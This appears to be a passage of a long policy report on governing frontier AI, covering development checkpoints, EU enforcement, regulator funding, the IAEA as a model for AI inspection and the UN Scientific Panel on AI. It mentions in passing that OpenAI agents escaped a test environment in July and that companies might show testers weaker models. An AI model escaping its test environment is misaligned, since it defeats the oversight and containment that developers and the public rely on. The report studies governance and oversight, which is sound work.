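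In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) want policymakers to oversee the writing of research protocols for such experiments. They blame badly designed experiments for the attack on Hugging Face and for attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. They think the companies could have foreseen the harm. They also cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many may be trivial, but nobody outside the companies can tell yet.

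A company can also avoid a release rule by never releasing the model. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The pause protects the public from misuse, but engineers can still use an unreleased model, and it may discover things that matter to everybody. In November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group.

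The companies have accepted the idea of earlier checks in their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to test models during training as well as before and after deployment, and to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the company can protect against it. But each company decides for itself whether it has met its conditions.

### Amodei's earlier checkpoints

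Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would put such checks into law. His outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and rules that pace the frontier as a whole. Larch would meet these checks in the following order:

| Moment | What the company would have to do | What the check might prevent |
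|---|---|---|
| Before training | Assess the risks, including security and alignment; the government could block the training | Training a model that the company can't protect or control |
| Before internal use | Assess the risks again; the government could block the use | Giving an unreliable agent access to important systems |
| Before Larch helps to build its successor | Wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency says so | Improvements too fast for people to follow |
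| Before public release | Pass tests by a government agency or a tester it licenses; the government could block the release | Criminal misuse |

Evaluators inside the company would follow the work throughout. Amodei also wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted by Lifland). That concern is understandable after what happened to Fable 5.

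Earlier checks have less evidence to draw on. Before training, Larch doesn't exist, so nobody can run it against a practice network. The assessors would have to rely on smaller models, forecasts, and an inspection of the company's security. They could tell whether the company has a secure test environment, which would have been useful in July, but they could only guess at how good Larch will be at chemistry.

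Thezvi doubts that the assessments would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it takes seriously, and he says that embedded evaluators haven't received the full access that the companies promised. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so companies would carry on as before with "a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. Their colleague Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies can spend on AI research. An inspector could check that limit without knowing *p*, although the limit would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research.

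Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But a bill in Congress from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

### Delay and advantage

Each checkpoint takes time. Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial", because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The public may gain less from the delay than Anthropic gives up. Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate that the pause delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

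Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same model. If the 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement from January 2027, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Lifland estimates would delay the two milestones by roughly two and four weeks respectively, if the company keeps it up. All of these figures are very uncertain, and they count only the time gained. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used its pause to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems, which may be worth more than the delay itself.

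Earlier checks could also protect the companies that are already ahead. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that it creates fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb. If a risk assessment cost $10 million, it would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. Sacks also thinks the rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Karpf (2026) made a related point about Amodei's first essay in September, writing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

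Sacks is right about fixed costs, but lawmakers could limit them by applying the rules only to frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train, and by paying for small developers' tests. Karpf's point is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but it doesn't show that the checks are a bad idea, since a company can profit from a sensible rule.

Anthropic's lobbying is a better test of its intentions than its policy paper. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". But according to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would require catastrophic harm to be imminent before the government could block a dangerous model. A 5% chance of catastrophe might well count as a significant risk,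 but few courts would call it imminent harm.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Release is still the decisive moment for any model whose weights the company publishes. A company might limit the damage from a dangerous model to a few weeks by switching it off on its own servers, but if thousands of people have downloaded the model, the damage can continue for years. *L* is therefore much larger for an open release, so the same test result could justify selling access to Larch but not publishing its weights.

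Filters offer little protection after an open release. Gomes cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that people can remove a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Testers deciding on an open release should therefore judge Larch without its safeguards, because some users will remove them the same day.

Gomes still opposes simply restricting open models. He argues that restrictions push people towards informal channels and foreign suppliers, where nobody supervises them, citing a smuggling network that shipped at least $160 million of controlled chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also notes that researchers removed the safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid customisation service, using as few as 10 examples and spending less than 20 cents. He would build controls into chips so that a regulator could check which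 models run on them. The idea is attractive for future chips, but companies have already installed millions without such controls.

### Certifying countries

A decision to withhold Larch has to bind a company that may not want to obey it and a government that may not want to enforce it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose using trade to bind both. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. If American law and regulators met the minimum standards, the United States would be certified, and its own regulators would deal with Larch.

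Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The organisation could make such bans a condition of certification. A country that left others to bear the cost of punishing a violator, as countries usually hope to do, would then lose its own certificate and, with it, market access.

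Trager and colleagues borrow from existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to oversee the airlines. Under this model, international inspectors would not need to see the inside of a frontier laboratory, so a government would have less reason to fear for its companies' secrets. The proposed organisation could offer to monitor companies for countries that lack the staff to do it themselves.

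The import ban would be much harder to enforce now than in 2023. Programmers everywhere write software with AI models, and that software ends up in cars, washing machines and accounting systems. A customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model wrote part of a car's braking code. A narrower ban on the models themselves would be easier to enforce, at least for those that run on a company's servers.

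The United States is the bigger difficulty. If it stayed out, members would have to ban American AI models, which many of their businesses rely on, and they would risk retaliation. The threat of a ban would work much better against a small country that hosted a careless developer. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start and admit others later, but the group would have to include some very large markets for an American company to worry about losing them.

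Emmanuel Macron has suggested the simpler condition that companies agree to the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets. He made the argument in a video message to the Bridgetown summit in November, dpa-AFX reports. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then. A market the size of the EU would give companies some reason to agree, but agreeing to principles requires very little of a company unless governments also make access depend on what it does.

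### What the European Union can enforce

The EU already links market access to legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from Larch's developer and obtain access to the model to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict Larch or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company for breaking the rules or refusing access to the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

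Britain's AISI has no such powers, and most of the international bodies that governments proposed in 2026 would not have them either. But under the EU system, unlike drug approval, the company may put Larch on the market without asking, and the Commission then has to find a reason to act. This may be enough for a model that stays on the company's servers, but an order to withdraw would come too late if the weights had been published.

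The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it offers little protection against an escape like the one in July. Small changes to a model are another gap. Gomes notes that under the Commission's guidelines, people become responsible for a model as its provider only if they modify it significantly, yet removing the safeguards takes hardly any computing power.

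It is unclear what would happen if Washington told a company to refuse the Commission access, as it did with Britain. The company would have to disobey one of them, and might launch Larch everywhere except Europe. Europeans would then lose the model's benefits but still be exposed to attacks by people who use it elsewhere.

### Who pays the regulator

Testing and enforcement cost money, which the AI companies can afford to provide. Under Hassabis's proposal and similar American plans, they would fund a standards body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their products, and many products with excellent ratings turned out to be nearly worthless.

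The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would use private auditors licensed by the government and paid by the AI companies. Sexton, who sees some merit in private auditors, warns that they could become rubber stamps. If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model, even during development. That power would at least cover Larch before its release. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a launch whether to block the model.

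Industry money does not always corrupt a regulator. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. Critics complain about this, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its drug to a rival agency, whereas a bank that disliked a credit rating could ask another firm for a better one. A compulsory levy on AI companies, with a public body choosing who tests each model, would stop them from shopping around for a favourable result. The companies should also be unable to cut the levy after a bad result.

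The Council on Foreign Relations would separate the sources of funding further. Only outside funds would pay for writing the standards that define a safe model, while the industry would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, and companies would have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The Council also expects allied governments to be reluctant to accept verdicts from an American body funded by American companies, and suggests reserving seats for them. Member states could fund an international tester instead, but then a large state that disliked a result could threaten to stop paying.

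## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model

Jonas Gahr Støre compared the institution he wants for frontier AI to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an international inspectorate founded in 1957 and funded by governments. The agency has reported several of its own members to the UN Security Council, but it has never decided whether a company may sell a product.

### Declarations, accounts and seals

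Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which all but five members promised not to build nuclear weapons. The members that made this promise must sign agreements with the IAEA to declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. These checks are called nuclear safeguards.

The state does most of the bookkeeping. Its officials divide nuclear plants into accounting areas, measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one, and send reports to the agency. They also send the design of a new plant before any nuclear material arrives, so that inspectors can plan where to measure.

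The inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material itself. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 250 kg. It should have 450 kg left. If the inspectors measure 447 kg, the agency records 3 kg as "material unaccounted for". Someone may have taken it, the measurements may be slightly off, or the uranium may be stuck in pipes and filters. Uranium stuck in equipment is hard to measure, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary of nuclear safeguards.

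Inspectors can't count everything again on each visit, so they put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms. If a seal is intact, they can usually assume the contents haven't changed. They also wipe surfaces to collect dust, because a few particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than the state declared.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state could deceive inspectors, including falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. An AI company could do something similar with little effort by giving testers a less dangerous version of a model than the one it plans to sell.

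### Eight kilograms and one month

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The agency's measure is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of it.

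The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The detection goals in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary roughly match those times:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
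| The same materials in used fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency may allow itself longer if it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material.

Once the quantity is fixed, inspectors can work out how many containers to check. Suppose a store has 100 canisters, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four. The 2001 glossary gives 90% as the "high" probability of detection. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four empty canisters, inspectors have to check 44, assuming their instruments always recognise an empty one. For the "low" probability of 20%, they only have to check six.

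Larch's testers can't do this calculation, because no agreed amount of hacking ability corresponds to 8 kg of plutonium. The significant quantities were the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the glossary, since the physics of a bomb hadn't changed, but a threshold for AI might be out of date within a year.

### What the agency leaves to governments

The IAEA leaves reactor licensing to national regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It publishes safety standards and sends experts to review a plant if the government invites them. Most of the standards are not binding in themselves, but a government can make them binding by writing them into national law.

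Nuclear safety inspectors check whether a reactor might melt down. Checking whether the plutonium is still there is a separate job, called safeguards. Whether Larch is safe enough to release is closer to a safety question, and on safety the IAEA can mostly only advise.

Some proposals for AI treat the IAEA's safety and safeguards work as one job. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls for an International AI Agency that would develop standards, monitor compliance and spread AI's benefits. He compares agreed methods for testing models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", but nuclear safeguards don't assess safety.

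The nuclear comparison is therefore a much more direct argument for inspecting what companies and states have declared than for approving releases. An agency like the IAEA could check that Larch's developer had trained it in the declared data centre, on the declared number of chips and with the promised security. National drug regulators are a better precedent for having the agency approve Larch's release as well.

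The IAEA's authority is also weakest over the states with the most dangerous technology. The NPT let the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, and these five offer civilian plants for inspection voluntarily. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only of particular sites and materials. In 2024 the agency applied nuclear safeguards in 190 states, made up of these eight countries and 182 with comprehensive agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agency with the same arrangement would have full inspection rights everywhere except the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models.

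### Iraq: a correct count of the wrong things

Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and found the declared material there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors returned with much stronger powers from the Security Council and discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting, in buildings they had not inspected.

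In 1993 the agency began a programme to improve its checks, which led to a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare more of its nuclear activities, including some research, and give inspectors access to more places.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. In 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, and the agency concluded that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. AI testers have the same difficulty, because a company that shows them one model may have a more capable one that it has not disclosed.

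### North Korea: found out, but not stopped

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1% of a significant quantity. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted and might have more than it had declared. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea kept nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and the agency's Board of Governors reported the country to the Security Council.

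In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. The agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors that December, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Iran, to November 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of uranium that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. The inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in.

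The Iranian news site Tabnak has published what it says is the text of the agency's latest report. In this account, the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and Iran's president signed a law in July suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. A second war began in February 2026.

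The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, with 23 members in favour, eight abstaining, and Russia, China and Niger against. This was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The move was largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions, as AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) noted. At a Council meeting in October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

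Inspectors had not returned to Iran's bombed sites by 19 November. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling". Reuters reports in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that the agency doesn't know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant or whether it contains nuclear material. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

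Before the bombing, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That contains at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than 10 significant quantities. The agency aimed to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but its inspectors had been away for 17 months. It said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Tabnak points out that this doesn't prove Iran has diverted anything. Grossi had said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants.

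### Has the agency failed?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often cite these cases. Belfield replies that most assessments consider the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on nuclear safeguards and monitoring for violations. The record supports him on monitoring, at least since 1991. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, but the agency then improved its methods. Its inspectors later caught North Korea's false declaration and found the traces in Iran.

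The inspectors were never mainly responsible for enforcement. The Board can report a state to the Security Council, but the Council must then decide whether to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s; today, nine do. The agency deserves some of the credit, though American and Soviet pressure on allies also mattered a great deal.

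An AI agency that relied on the Council would have even more trouble, because the United States and China both have vetoes. The United States could block any resolution against Larch's developer.

Belfield therefore suggests a penalty that bypasses the Council. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the AI agency had found to comply with the standards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't escape the penalty by stockpiling them. Like the import bans Trager and colleagues proposed, this would work better against most other countries than against the United States, whose companies design many of the chips. Belfield also expects the agency to start among American allies, without China, so it would not inspect the second-largest developer of frontier models.

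Some researchers would rely more on threats. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the ability to attack each other's AI infrastructure deters rival powers from seeking dominance through AI. The strikes on Iran show the risk of carrying out such a threat. They destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, but afterwards nobody outside Iran could account for the uranium. Model weights would be easier than uranium to move to safety, and much harder to trace.

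### Agreement on the danger

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They cover the first years of nuclear technology, international institutions, safety regulation within one country, and strategy between rival powers. The IAEA is a frequent model for an international institution, but most of the works that discuss it stress its limits, and many reject copying any single existing body.

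Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can borrow ideas from nuclear policy, such as deterrence, and learn from its failures. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, because governments in the 1940s considered international control of nuclear technology. This is a good defence of the research but a weaker one of politicians who use the IAEA as a blueprint, because a blueprint works only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. The comparison can also mislead the public, who may wrongly assume that the IAEA approves reactors.

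One common objection is that states agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but still disagree about AI. Belfield replies that the key states already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing new models will provide evidence on the points they still dispute. Events since he wrote this in 2024 have partly supported him. The US government cited national security when it restricted Fable 5, and it now has a classified test of models' hacking ability. But it has concluded that Americans should do the testing.

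The nuclear precedent also suggests that agreeing on the danger isn't enough to secure international control. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

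The United States and China might reach a similar bargain over AI, perhaps to keep dangerous models away from criminals and smaller states. That would be worth having, but it could let them inspect other countries without inspecting each other. That would do little for the countries whose right to assurance Accascina defends.

### Inspecting the hardware

Another objection is that plutonium is a physical material, while a model is a file. Belfield accepts this objection for finished models but not for training. He expects that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Only a few companies could afford such a run, and it would be very hard to hide.

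Few companies make the necessary equipment, either. Many steps in producing advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, according to Belfield, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has between six and 59 manufacturers. The finished chips are also concentrated in two countries. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15%. An inspectorate could therefore cover most of the hardware if those two governments consented, though both would be hard to persuade.

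Belfield describes how the inspections might work. Companies would tell their governments before starting a very large training run. A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard, and reports from six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, would be enough to start it. Auditors could then send mathematical puzzles to chips chosen at random. A chip busy training an undeclared model wouldn't return the answers in time, so the auditors would learn that it was busy but not what it was working on. They might eventually visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

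Auditors could do this with few checks. Suppose a company reports that 100,000 chips are idle but is secretly training a model on a tenth of them. If the auditors send puzzles to 22 chips at random, they have a 90% chance of reaching at least one busy chip. But they can't send puzzles to chips that aren't in the registry, which is the weakness that Iraq exploited. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of controlled chips, though a frontier training run needs more than a few smuggled shipments could supply.

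### Cheaper training and copied weights

Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power. He concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms made training far cheaper, or if companies learned to spread it over many small data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that it claimed could rival leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Gomes treats this as evidence that export controls alone can't prevent highly capable models from emerging. DeepSeek may have understated the cost, but Gomes's general point is hard to dispute.

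Suppose Larch takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and better methods cut the number needed for an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. After three years, another company could match Larch with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below even the European threshold of 10²⁵. Inspectors would miss that model unless they kept lowering their threshold, which would mean inspecting many more companies. Hardware inspections could therefore find the first models with a dangerous ability, but probably not the later ones. Finding the first ones would still give governments and software companies some time to prepare.

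Copying is a more basic problem because it leaves nothing missing for inspectors to find. They can discover the theft of 8 kg of plutonium by measuring what is left, but if someone copies Larch's weights, the company still has the original. A thief who already has suitable computers can also use the copy immediately, whereas the IAEA's detection goals rely on stolen material taking weeks or months to convert. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

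The Hugging Face website already hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and people can run smaller versions of some on ordinary computers. Most of these models are harmless or not very capable, but no chip inspector could keep track of who uses the rest.

Inspecting hardware also reveals little about what a declared model does. A data centre could use the same amount of electricity for harmless work as for an attack. An inspector who found the declared number of chips in the right building would have learned nothing about the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

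Hardware inspections would therefore be most useful for enforcing a promise not to train certain models in secret, or a limit on computing power such as the one Lifland prefers. Somebody would still have to test Larch to learn whether it is dangerous.

### Kozyulin's doubt

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart of the IAEA is unlikely. He told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that anyone who calls for a comprehensive ban has to explain how to verify it, and that verification is "technically practically impossible". He pointed out that the most advanced work may be secret, and that the technology has many users, often has both civilian and military uses, spreads quickly, and can become part of many other systems.

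Nuclear inspectors already face some of these difficulties. States keep their nuclear work secret too, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors measure how far a plant enriches uranium and check where the uranium goes. Kozyulin is probably right about the number of users and the speed of copying, which have no good nuclear equivalent.

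But he was talking about a comprehensive ban, which is far harder to verify than a rule about very large training runs. An inspectorate might be able to watch the few companies that can afford such runs without knowing what millions of people do with the models afterwards. Gomes, who doubts that governments can stop models from spreading, still wants an international body with a role like the IAEA's. Baker, another researcher whose work Hatz reviews, thinks verification could become manageable if states concentrated on chips and developed the methods early.

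Developing those methods could take years. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. States didn't agree on the model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency began.

### How much carries over

| Feature of the nuclear regime | AI counterpart | Does it carry over? |
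|---|---|---|
| States declare all their nuclear material | Companies and states declare large training runs and data centres | Yes, for very large runs |
| A significant quantity, such as 8 kg of plutonium | A threshold of computing power or capability | Poorly, because the right threshold keeps changing |
| Accounts that show when material is missing | A registry of advanced chips; records of who holds the weights | Yes for chips; no for weights, because a copy leaves the original in place |
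| Seals, cameras and random checks | Checks that chips are doing what the company declared | Probably, but the methods need more development |
| Detection goals that match the time needed to make bomb parts | Checks before someone can misuse a stolen model | No, because a copied model is ready to use |
| Additional Protocol, with access to more places | Access to data centres and models that a company hasn't declared | Yes in principle, if states agree |
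| Reports of non-compliance to the Security Council | Reports on states that break AI rules | Weakly, because the United States and China have vetoes |
| Access to civilian nuclear technology for states that accept inspections | Access to advanced chips for states that comply | Yes for most importers; much less for the United States |
| Voluntary inspections in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Voluntary inspections in the United States and China | It could, but it would leave out most frontier models |
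| National regulators license reactors | National regulators approve models | Yes, but this is no precedent for approval by an international body |

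## Why scientific panels are told not to prescribe policy

The governments that created the UN Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 borrowed a rule from climate science that scientific assessments should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Under this rule, the Panel may report that models like Larch can take over a company's network, but it may not say that governments should keep those models off the market.

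### How the climate panel works

The UN's weather and environment agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its authors read the published studies, judge how well they agree and write long chapters, which other experts and governments review. The IPCC does no research of its own.

Each IPCC report has a Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates go through line by line until they agree on the wording. They then accept the chapters as a whole, without debating each line (IPCC, 2024). The authors attend these sessions to keep the summary faithful to the chapters, but they may also have to edit the chapters afterwards to match the summary.

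Under the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted, its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts that bear on a particular policy. An author can therefore write that a carbon tax would probably cut emissions by a certain amount, but not that governments should introduce one. If delegates can't reach consensus, scientific disagreements go into the report and disagreements about policy go into the record of the meeting. The IPCC (2010) later described its goal as information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

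Neutrality makes line-by-line approval easier, because a government is more likely to agree to a summary if no sentence tells it what to do. Once it has agreed to every sentence, it can't easily disown the summary.

### The trouble with the word "dangerous"

The IPCC was less careful about this boundary at first. According to Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, one of its working groups debated policy alternatives during the first assessment, from 1988 to 1990. Several developing countries objected because they didn't want climate policy made in a body where experts from richer countries greatly outnumbered theirs. In 1990 governments set up a separate committee to negotiate a climate treaty, and the IPCC increasingly saw itself as a scientific body. The rule against prescribing policy therefore partly protected poorer countries from decisions by richer countries' experts.

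The treaty committed states to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but didn't say how much warming was dangerous. A diagram drawn for the IPCC's 2001 report, known as "burning embers", used blurred colours to show how the damage would grow as temperatures rose, so that policymakers could judge for themselves where the danger began. An American government reviewer thought that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought the diagram showed the danger starting at too high a temperature.

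The dispute continued through the next two reports. One American reviewer found the approach almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted the authors to engage with the proposed limit of 2°C. Later, Britain and Slovenia asked for the diagram's dotted lines to be removed so that it would look neutral. The dispute continued even though the authors hadn't recommended a policy. An AI panel that called a model dangerous could expect a similar argument.

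### The rule in the UN Scientific Panel's mandate

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks the Panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The phrase was already in a June draft from the United Nations (2025), so it wasn't a last-minute concession. The Panel can also publish short thematic briefs, and its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel is not allowed to cover military AI.

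The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and don't represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General chose the nominees after an open call that drew applicants from more than 140 countries, and the Assembly appointed them together. In March 2026 the members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

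The resolution gives the Panel no new money. UN staff must support it from existing resources, but they do not review or approve its findings. States, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions if these are made public, so an AI company could help pay for a panel that assesses AI.

Governments considered keeping more control. In April 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a council of 40 member states that could amend the experts' report by a two-thirds majority and would have to approve the final version by the same majority. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote. If all 40 voted, a change would need 27 votes, so no government could weaken a finding alone, but 14 governments could block approval of the report.

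*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke, 2026) recounts the dispute over the Panel's independence. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Developing countries wanted this government role in 2025 because they feared that other countries' experts would decide without them. The same fear had led them in 1990 to want policy kept away from a body of experts.

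The richer countries largely prevailed. The Panel must not prescribe policy, like the IPCC, but unlike the IPCC it does not need governments to approve its reports. This makes it much faster, since an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, but no government has committed itself to anything the Panel writes. The resolution also leaves the Panel to decide how to review drafts and settle disagreements. Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay independent of the technology industry, because four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies.

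Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which likewise makes no policy recommendations. He takes advice from a panel that includes nominees from 30 countries, according to the UK government's page on the report's procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The report should explain where experts disagree and why.

| | IPCC | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
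|---|---|---|---|
| What governments do with the text | Review drafts, approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | Hear updates and the finished report | Nominate advisers to the chair |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year | About a year |
| What happens to disagreements | Scientific ones go into the report, political ones into the meeting record | The resolution doesn't say | The report can note dissenting views |

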